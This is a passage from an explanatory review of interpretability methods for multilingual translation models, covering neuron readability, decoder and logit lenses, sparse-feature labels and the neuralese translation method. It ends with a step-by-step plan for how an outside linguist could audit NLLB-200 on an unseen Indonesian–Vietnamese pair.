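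The argument fails at a nonlinearity, a step that changes each number separately and does more than multiply and add. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns the original plural present, (1, −1), into (1, 0). It leaves the rotated version, (1.41, 0), unchanged, and rotating that back gives (1, −1), so the two networks no longer compute the same thing. The units inside a feed-forward step, called neurons, pass through such a nonlinearity, so replacing them with mixtures of each other would generally change what the network computes. This makes individual neurons special, but it doesn't guarantee that people can make sense of them.

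### Are neurons readable after all?

The usual view was once that a representation with no readable structure could not be put into words. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread such cases. The cat-and-car neuron apparently responded to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Cammarata also describes a neuron in a language model that first detected "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who hasn't followed the neuron's training would see no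 connection between its responses.

A neuron's positive activations form one pole and its negative activations form the other. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, roughly 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these figures are imprecise because they depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. For example, they depend on whether similar idioms in two languages count as the same thing, which matters a lot for a multilingual model.

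The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how well AI agents' descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B predicted the neurons' activations. Given only a description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, and it is easier to tell a passage about Colorado from random text than from a passage about Utah. In a stricter test, the team replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

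*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that, in the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. So a description of when a neuron fires can miss what it adds to the output.

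*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of how top models work is understood. Readable parts can also be too numerous to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs active per token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

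None of these studies tested a dedicated translation model. The vectors that auditors usually compare, such as NLLB-200's encoder output, also come from the residual stream, where the rotation argument applies. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects the stream to represent more features than it has dimensions, but doesn't expect the same of the neurons. Still, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by its activation. If the neurons were readable, an auditor could describe part of an encoder vector by listing their contributions. The rest of the vector comes from attention heads.

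A multilingual audit would need careful labels. A neuron that fires mostly on Hindi text could be labelled "Hindi", but "Devanagari letters" might be more accurate. Verma and colleagues' romanised sentences can help decide between the two.

### Decoding an unfinished encoding

A translator already contains a device that turns vectors into words, namely its decoder. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, gave the decoder of the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 the vectors from a middle encoder layer instead of the last one:

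$\text{DecoderLens}(W, i) = \text{decoder}(f(\text{encoder}_i(W)))$

Here $W$ is the source sentence, $i$ is the layer, and $f$ is the normalization that usually follows the last layer. For "In late 2017, Siminoff appeared on shopping television channel QVC", the French outputs meant roughly this:

| Encoder layer | Meaning of the French output |
|---|---|
| 1 | In television, one can take a break in the conversation |
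| 4 | In 2017, the television's television channel was put up for sale |
| 5 | In 2017, Siminoff appeared on the TV channel QVC |
| 7 | The same, with "shopping" added |
| 11 and 12 | The same, with "late" added |

The name "Siminoff" must come from the vectors, because the decoder has no other access to the source sentence. The fluent French, however, may come from the decoder itself. When Langedijk and colleagues applied the method to a small model that solves logic formulas, the decoder produced correctly formatted answers even from random noise. So the well-formed sentence at layer 1 doesn't show that the encoder has represented an idea about television and conversation. The mention of a sale at layer 4 could mean that the encoder had represented "shopping" incorrectly or that the decoder's output was unreliable because the vectors were unfamiliar.

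Translation quality rose quickly about halfway through the encoder when the target language was French, Italian or Dutch, but not when it was Xhosa or Zulu. NLLB-200's encoder doesn't receive the target tag, so the difference must come from the decoder. Langedijk and colleagues likewise suspect that the decoder handles intermediate vectors poorly when generating low-resource languages.

For the same reason, a word missing from the decoder's output doesn't prove that the information is missing from the representation. An early layer may represent "late" in a form the decoder can't use. Decoding from a middle layer can also give better answers than the normal output. When the team asked the question-answering model Flan-T5 for the capitals of 193 countries, with normal capitalisation, all three sizes of the model did best when the decoder read an intermediate encoder layer.

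An auditor can use DecoderLens to generate hypotheses, running it on noise and on another sentence's vectors as controls. Content that appears only with the original sentence's vectors is evidence about the encoder.

### Do language models think in English?

Large language models allow a simpler readout called the logit lens. A model normally multiplies its final vector by an output matrix $U$ to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector $h$ from an earlier layer:

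$P(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(U h)$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens on Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. In one prompt, they gave four French words with their Chinese translations and then asked for the Chinese for "fleur". In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the lens found no relevant word in the first 40 layers. It favoured English ("flower") from about layer 41 to 70, and Chinese ("花") only in the last ten.

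The lens misses anything in the vector that doesn't affect the token scores directly, so Wendler and colleagues don't conclude that the model translates into English and then into Chinese. Suppose "flower" has the output direction (1, 0, 0), "花" has (0, 1, 0), and a middle-layer vector is (2, 1, 5). The scores are 2 and 1, so the lens gives "flower". But the third coordinate makes up 25 of the vector's squared length of 30, and a later layer could read from it that the answer should be in Chinese.

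In Llama-2, too, most of the middle-layer vectors pointed away from the output tokens. Wendler and colleagues therefore propose that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, defend the stronger claim that models make key decisions in an English-centred space. They had four models write sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate readouts. For Mandarin, it appeared for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of the four, and 71% in Gemma-2-27B. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first. In Aya and Llama, words such as prepositions and articles rarely did.

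Their second experiment doesn't depend on the lens. They added a topic vector to the model's internal state to make it write about a topic such as animals. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the output language. This is better evidence because the intervention changes the output, but the English vectors could also be working better because a model that has read mostly English represents English sentences more accurately, so averaging them gives a cleaner topic vector.

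The most serious problem for these readouts comes from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026). It used lenses that have to be fitted to sample texts, which estimate how changes in a middle-layer vector affect the final prediction. Fitting one lens on English text and another on Chinese gave different answers for the same vectors:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which the English and Chinese lenses give different top tokens, depending on the layer | 51–80% | 64–100% |

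In Ministral, refitting a lens on other text in the same language changed the top token on only 1% to 10% of prompts. For 39 of 80 Qwen prompts, the predictions were mostly in Latin script with the English lens and mostly in Chinese script with the Chinese one. This happened less often when the lenses were fitted on 300 texts instead of 100. Wendler and colleagues used the plain logit lens, which isn't fitted on any text, so the result doesn't directly refute theirs. But it shows that the apparent language of a vector can come from the lens.

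The "tuned lens", which is fitted to the model's final answers, wouldn't settle the dispute. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because it is trained to predict the final Chinese word, which would hide any English stage. The plain lens has a different weakness, because the middle layers aren't trained to work with the output matrix, so *The Latin Substrate* (2026) restricts its readouts to the last ten layers.

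Agreement between different methods is more convincing. In Qian and Scherrer's translations from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. In their patching experiments, they also found that English takes effect early. However, the source sentences in this readout were English, so some of those words could have carried over from the source.

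Languages can share features in a model's middle layers without English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), a small GPT-2 model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese shared features across languages most widely in its middle layers, as did models trained mostly on English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found high probabilities for Japanese tokens from the early layers of a model adapted to Japanese. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) hypothesizes instead that large models rely more on separate subspaces for individual languages than on a shared one.

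"Thinks in English" is therefore an overstatement. The evidence supports only the claim that, in models trained mainly on English, the middle-layer vectors for content words often lie closer to English output tokens than to those of the target language. The Indonesian–Vietnamese test with two words for "we" is a way to check this without a lens, because the distinction between those words would be lost if the middle layers held an ordinary English sentence.

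### How reliable are labels for sparse features?

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a sum of learned features. Researchers usually label each feature by collecting the texts on which it is most active and having a person or a language model describe what those texts have in common. Each feature is a direction that rotates with the vectors, so rotation is not a problem for this method.

One can also label a feature with the output token whose direction is most similar to its own. But even a random direction has a nearest token. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) found that 99% of random directions in Llama-3.1-8B had a cosine similarity below 0.078 with their nearest token, so they treated only higher values as better than chance.

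Even a good label may not predict what a feature does. Tumurchuluun and colleagues selected features that distinguished stereotyped from neutral answers about categories such as age or disability. Of the 139 features with ready-made descriptions, 123 had descriptions that matched the category. But removing a feature sometimes reduced the measured bias and sometimes increased it. In the translation experiments described earlier, most features that recurred across languages were also false leads.

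Boguraev and colleagues avoided sparse features for two further reasons, both from earlier research. Autoencoders find "interpretable" features even in untrained models, and training an autoencoder again can produce different features. An auditor who trained a second autoencoder might therefore describe the same vectors differently.

The surprising result on untrained models has a simple possible explanation. Before training, a network assigns "Lisbon" its own random vector, which the later layers turn into another distinctive vector. An autoencoder can then learn a feature that is active only for "Lisbon". A label for that feature would accurately describe the text that activates it, but not anything the model has learned, since the model is untrained.

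Before relying on a label such as "polite request", an auditor should check that the feature reappears in a second training run and that the same procedure doesn't find an equally good feature in an untrained copy of the model. The label should also predict the feature's activity on new sentences in several languages. If the auditor claims that the model uses the feature, removing it has to change how polite the translations are.

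### Translating a vector by the beliefs it produces

In *Translating Neuralese* (2017), Andreas, Dragan and Klein instead translated messages according to what a listener could infer from them. They trained pairs of artificial agents to play cooperative games by exchanging vectors, which the researchers called "neuralese". In one game, two cars that could not see each other had to cross an intersection without colliding. No parallel texts existed in neuralese and English, so the researchers compared the situations in which agents sent a vector with those in which human players used a phrase.

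Let $x_a$ be what the speaker sees and $x_b$ what the listener sees. A message $z$ gives a rational listener the belief

$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b)$

The best translation of $z$ is the phrase $z'$ with the lowest value of

$q(z, z') = \text{average over contexts of } \sum_{x_a} p(x_a \mid z, x_b) \log \dfrac{p(x_a \mid z, x_b)}{p(x_a \mid z', x_b)}$

This is zero if the vector and the phrase always produce the same belief.

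Suppose there are three equally likely shapes: a large one with few sides, a large hexagon and a small one with many sides. One language has a word for "hexagon", and the other has only "few" and "many". A listener who hears "hexagon" knows which shape is meant. A listener who hears "many" is left with two possibilities, so $q$ for "many" is log 2, or about 0.69. "Few" rules out the hexagon, so its $q$ is infinite, and the method chooses "many".

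But if the listener's task is to pull a lever marked "large" or "small", "few" would be more useful, because it always leads the listener to pull "large". A translation can be as accurate as the vocabulary allows and still lead to the wrong action. Andreas and colleagues accept this because they want people to form true beliefs about the system. They also prove that if $q$ is at most $D$, a rational listener loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shapes example, that limit is 1.18, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

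In games about colours and birds, the method beat both random choice and ordinary translation by co-occurrence. It had more difficulty in the driving game, where a simulated human listener correctly identified which of two situations a translated vector came from 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Two artificial agents communicating without translation reached 85%. Some of the loss was probably unavoidable, because the method could only choose from phrases that human players had used.

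Andreas and colleagues suggest extending the idea to encoder-decoder models, with the encoder as speaker and the decoder as listener. For the Indonesian "Kami akan berangkat besok", the gloss "We will leave tomorrow" would leave open whether "we" includes the person addressed. "We, but not you, will leave tomorrow" would be the better translation of the encoder's vectors if they preserve that distinction, and "We will leave tomorrow" would be better if they don't.

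A translator's encoder always gives the same sentence the same vectors, and almost always gives different sentences different ones. An ideal listener could therefore identify the exact source sentence, and the best "translation" of the vectors would be that sentence. To get a more informative answer, an auditor has to add noise to the vectors or limit what the listener can do. Andreas and colleagues' agents communicated over a channel that already added some noise. In an audit of a translator, the auditor would have to choose how much to add, and the answer would depend on that choice.

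### Is a readable form necessary for understanding?

One position is that we cannot understand a representation unless it has a readable form. Behavioural tests find only the problems someone thought to test for. A complete description in readable parts, like the entries of a hand-designed interlingua, could reveal the others.

The opposing position is that correct predictions about behaviour are enough. Boguraev and colleagues' direction for singular and plural can be written only as a list of numbers, but one can use it to predict the effect of swapping values along it, even in languages not used to find it. Readable descriptions also need such tests, as the features from untrained models show. Even Tigges and colleagues support their claim that neurons are readable by using the descriptions to make predictions.

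Some of the field has moved towards the second position, though not necessarily for philosophical reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully decomposing models into interpretable parts and now gives more weight to research that can help safety work within 18 months.

For an auditor, the choice of position matters less than it might seem:

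| Audit claim | If a readable form is necessary | If tested predictions are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Translations have more similar vectors than unrelated sentences | Holds as a measurement | Holds |
| Swapping values along one direction changes singular to plural | Holds as a fact about behaviour, but doesn't explain it | Holds |
| A certain feature represents politeness | Needs a tested label and an account of how the model uses the feature | Holds if the label passes its tests |
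| The middle layers contain an English sentence | Not established | Not established |
| The vectors contain only meaning and no trace of the source language | Needs a complete description, which nobody has | Can fail a test but never pass them all |

Punglia and colleagues' experiment shows why the last claim is hard to establish. When they deleted the directions that separated languages, the original classifier failed in three of the four models, but a newly trained classifier still worked.

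## What does an outside linguist need to audit a model?

To audit how a model translates an unseen pair, an outside linguist needs the model's weights, a list of the pairs it trained on, and speakers of both languages. Without the list, nobody can tell whether the pair was unseen. NLLB-200 is a good candidate because Meta has published its weights and its list of training pairs.

### What each level of access allows

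Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal vectors. Outside-the-box access means information about how the developer built the model, including its training data. For a translation model, a finer division is more useful:

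| Access | What a linguist can test | What remains untestable |
|---|---|---|
| Translations only | Whether direct translation keeps a distinction that English loses | How similar two languages' vectors are, or what any layer represents |
| Output probabilities | Whether a distinction has an effect too weak to change the translation | The same |
| Internal vectors | Similarity by layer, and whether a probe can read a grammatical feature | Whether the model uses what the probe reads |
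| Power to change the vectors | Whether a change in the vectors alters the translation | Whether the model learned this without direct examples of the pair |
| List of training pairs | Whether the pair was unseen | Everything about the vectors, if the linguist has only the list |

A linguist who has only translations cannot be sure that even a comparison of direct and pivot translation is valid, because a company's service may translate through English without telling its users. Output probabilities help only if the linguist can get them for sentences they choose, and some services give them only for text the model produced.

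White-box access typically doesn't include the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. A linguist can therefore download a model, measure every layer and still not know whether it was trained on the language pair.

### Accidental translations

Large language models learn mostly from ordinary text, much of it from the web, and some of that text contains translations that nobody included on purpose. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) looked for these translations in the training text of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. One program tagged the language of every token and picked out passages that contained English and another language. A second program turned the sentences in each of those passages into vectors and counted two sentences as translations if their vectors were close enough.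 Only 0.34% of passages contained a translated pair, but that came to more than 30 million pairs, including some for each of the 44 languages studied.

PaLM's training data must contain more translations than the search found, because the search couldn't detect translations shorter than a sentence and ignored pairs without English. It therefore can't show whether the data included a Portuguese sentence next to its Spanish translation.

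Such small amounts greatly affect translation quality, at least in small models. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English and either German, Spanish or French. Removing every document that mixed two languages, about 2% of the text, cut the average BLEU score from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the translated documents, which made up 14% of those removed and less than 0.3% of all the text, brought the score back to 20.2. The effect may shrink as models grow. When Briakou and colleagues removed translations from the training text of smaller versions of PaLM, translation from well-resourced languages into English lost 7.4 BLEU points with 1 billion parameters and about 2 to 3 with 8 billion.

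A linguist can't rule out rare translations by checking a sample of the training text. If they read 10,000 random documents and find no Indonesian–Vietnamese translations, up to 0.03% of all the documents could still contain them (at 95% confidence). In a billion documents, that would be 300,000.

Searching within documents may not be enough either. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on mostly English text and added Indonesian and Chinese in different ways:

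| Added text | Indonesian→English | English→Indonesian |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian and Chinese sentences only | 5.92 | 2.38 |
| The same with their English translations, but shuffled apart | 14.69 | 1.98 |
| The same with each translation next to its original | 27.48 | 21.95 |

Each BLEU score comes from a single training run. If the second row is right, a model can learn something about translating into English even from translations that do not appear near their originals. Qorib and colleagues also found that models trained on one direction could not translate in the other. A linguist should still check the training data for both directions, because the pair is not unseen if either one is present.

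Studies of language models sometimes use "zero-shot" in a weaker sense. *How Multilingual Are Large Language Models Fine-Tuned for Translation?* (2024) sorts language pairs by whether their languages appeared in the translation examples used for fine-tuning. This is reasonable for studying fine-tuning, but the original training text of Llama 2, the underlying model, may contain translations between the two languages.

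### NLLB-200's list of training pairs

It would be a mistake to assume that every pair without English was unseen for NLLB-200. According to *No Language Left Behind*, the final model trained on 1,220 pairs in both directions, which is 2,440 of the 40,602 possible directions. If all 201 pairs with English are among them, 1,019 are pairs without English. (Meta's team had mined text for more pairs than this, but used mined text for only 784.) Japanese–Korean, the famous unseen pair of Google's 2016 model, was a trained pair for NLLB-200, according to *How Multilingual Are Large Language Models Fine-Tuned for Translation?*

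Meta's code repository contains the full list in lang_pairs.txt, along with separate lists for existing parallel text and mined text. Hugging Face hosts a public release of the mined text, so a linguist can read some of the sentences as well as the names of the pairs.

The list is more informative than a similar list would be for a language model, because Meta trained the final NLLB-200 only on translation examples. Meta's team had also tried training it to restore corrupted text in a single language, but dropped this when it stopped helping. The training data therefore included no ordinary web documents that might contain unlisted translations.

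Mislabelled sentences remain a risk. Meta's language-identification program recognised only 46.5% of the Bosnian sentences in a clean test set, and probably labelled most of the rest as Croatian. So the Croatian–Vietnamese text could contain Bosnian even if Bosnian–Vietnamese isn't on the list. The 600-million-parameter version was trained to imitate a larger model, so a linguist would also want to ask Meta whether that stage used any additional pairs.

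NLLB-200 averaged 35.4 chrF++ on unseen directions and 39.5 on trained directions without English. Meta's team chose pairs of similar languages when adding mined text, so part of the gap may exist because the unseen pairs were inherently harder to translate.

### Which models are available?

| | Weights | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 | Public, for non-commercial use | Public list |
| Omnilingual MT | Apparently unreleased as of late November 2026 | Data sources described, but both versions build on Llama 3, whose training text is not public |
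| Translators built on other open language models | Often public | Fine-tuning pairs sometimes known, original training text usually not |

Alastruey and colleagues say that Omnilingual MT's evaluation data and leaderboard are freely available, but they do not say this of its weights. Meta's project page still had no link to any weights in late November. Access to the weights would help with typological tests, because the model covers 1,600 languages. But even with the weights, a linguist could not be sure which pairs were unseen, because Llama 3's training text would still be unavailable.

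A model can be announced before its weights are released. In August 2026, *WMT26 Translation Model* was a placeholder on Hugging Face for a model whose weights were awaiting internal approval. Other weights seem to be public. OpenTrain AI summarises a study that adapted Google's Gemma 3 models to translation, and links to a release on Hugging Face. A linguist could measure and change vectors in these models, but couldn't use them to support claims about unseen pairs, because Google hasn't published Gemma 3's training text.

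Mathewson, a single researcher outside Meta, studied the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 using only the public weights, and has released the code and data.

### An audit of one pair

The following procedure tests Indonesian→Vietnamese translation in the same version of NLLB-200. It uses the two Indonesian words for "we", "kita" (which includes the listener) and "kami" (which doesn't). All sample sizes and thresholds are illustrative unless a study is named.

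1. **Check the list.** Search the full list for Indonesian–Vietnamese in both directions, and for close relatives such as Malay–Vietnamese. If any of these appears, choose another pair in which both languages make the distinction, such as Cebuano and Telugu, and check again. This may well be necessary, because Indonesian and Vietnamese both have plenty of text. Also note any third language that the model trained on with both. If that language has two words for "we", the model could have learned the distinction through it.

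2. **State the claim and what would refute it.** The claim here has two parts. The first is that the distinction between "kita" and "kami" affects the Vietnamese translation. Failing step 4 would refute it, provided the model passes the check in step 3. The second is that the encoder represents the distinction in a form shared by unrelated languages, and that the decoder uses it. Failing step 6 or 7 would count against this. Publish the claim, the sentences and the thresholds before running the model.

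3. **Fix the sentences and controls.** Write 100 minimal pairs that differ only in "kita" and "kami", and have two Indonesian speakers approve each one. Write another 100 pairs that differ in something English also expresses, such as "today" and "tomorrow". If the model translates fewer than 90 of these control pairs correctly, stop and report that it handles Indonesian→Vietnamese too poorly for the test. Record the exact version of the model and the input format, since Hugging Face changed the default in 2023.

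4. **Compare direct and pivot translation.** Translate every sentence directly, through English and through Tagalog, with random sampling turned off. Take the minimal pairs whose two direct translations use different words for "we", and count how many are the right way round. The first part of the claim passes if guessing would do as well less than 1% of the time, for example with 16 out of 20. With fewer than seven such pairs, even a perfect result can't pass. In that case, use the output probabilities and require the correct preference in at least 63 of the 100 pairs. If translation through English passes too, the English sentences are giving the distinction away and need replacing.

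5. **Measure similarity by layer.** Run 1,000 BOUQuET sentences through the encoder in both languages and compute translation retrieval at each of the twelve layers. Do the same for single words, using Mathewson's 101 concepts. Word-level retrieval matters because sentence averages can hide a serious problem. When Shao and colleagues removed the mixed-language documents, sentence retrieval at layer 12 fell only from 93.7% to 92.5%, while word retrieval fell from 68.7% to 55.1%. For comparison, repeat both measurements on 19 trained pairs without English, with similar amounts of text. Choose the layer using half of the items and score the other half. Call the unseen pair poorly aligned if it scores below all 19, which would happen 5% of the time if it were no different from them. This step describes the pair but doesn't decide the claim.

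6. **Test one typological prediction.** WALS records which languages have separate words for the two meanings of "we". Choose seven from different families, such as Indonesian, Vietnamese, Tamil, Marathi, Guaraní, Quechua and Aymara, with 40 minimal pairs in each. Find the direction that separates the two meanings in six languages, measure how well it separates them in the seventh, and repeat until each language has been the seventh. A probe can't succeed here by recognising the language, because both meanings occur in every language. But all 40 pairs in a language contain the same two pronouns, so they amount to little more than one data point. To allow for this, swap the labels "includes" and "excludes" for whole languages at a time. Seven languages have 64 distinct labellings, and the prediction passes if the true one gives the best average score. The probability of that happening by chance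 is 1 in 64, or 1.6%.

7. **Intervene.** Find the direction again without Indonesian and Vietnamese. Push the encoder's vectors for the "kami" sentences along it, by the average gap between the two meanings in the other languages, and measure how much the probability of the Vietnamese word that includes the listener rises. Do the same with 99 random directions. This step passes if the real direction has a larger effect than all of them, which has a 1% probability by chance. If the push also garbles the control sentences, it is too strong to be informative.

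8. **Have native speakers judge the translations.** Mix the outputs of the three routes and hide which is which. Three Vietnamese speakers say who "we" refers to in each translation and whether the sentence is acceptable. Use the majority judgment to score step 4. If the speakers are not unanimous on more than a fifth of the sentences, call that step undecided.

9. **Report everything.** Publish every output and mark each test as passed, failed or undecided, including tests that stopped early. Claim only what passed. If step 4 passes but step 6 or 7 fails, the model keeps the distinction, but the audit has found no evidence of a shared form that the decoder uses.

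Even a fully successful audit would apply only to this one trained model. A broader claim would need a comparison like the one in *Double Trouble* (2026). *Double Trouble* tests whether learning a second language changes how a model represents English, and compares that change with the differences between English-only models trained from different random starting points. An outside linguist with one public model can't make that comparison.

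### Who takes part, and what it costs

The audit needs a linguist, someone who can program, and speakers of all seven languages. The speakers should help write the sentences as well as judge the output, because they can tell when a sentence sounds unnatural. For one of its data sets, *No Language Left Behind* required translators to be native speakers with at least two to three years of experience and a relevant degree, or three to five years without one. People who know both Indonesian and Vietnamese well may be hard to find, so Indonesian speakers can check the source sentences and Vietnamese speakers can judge the translations.

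The linguist mostly needs speakers' time. Writing the 440 sentence pairs takes about 73 hours, assuming an illustrative ten minutes per pair. Three people then judge 200 sentences, each translated by three routes, which takes another 30 hours in total at a minute per judgment. By comparison, Meta's human evaluation of NLLB-200 covered 51 directions with 1,012 sentences each.

Computing is relatively inexpensive. The 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200 takes up about 2.4 gigabytes at full precision, so it runs on an ordinary laptop. But the largest version has 54.5 billion parameters and takes up at least 109 gigabytes at half precision, so it needs several data-centre processors.

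A linguist can be certain of a model's training data by training a new model, but this is far more expensive. Each of the twelve models that Shao and colleagues trained took about 6,144 A100 processor-hours, or around $12,000 at an assumed $2 an hour.
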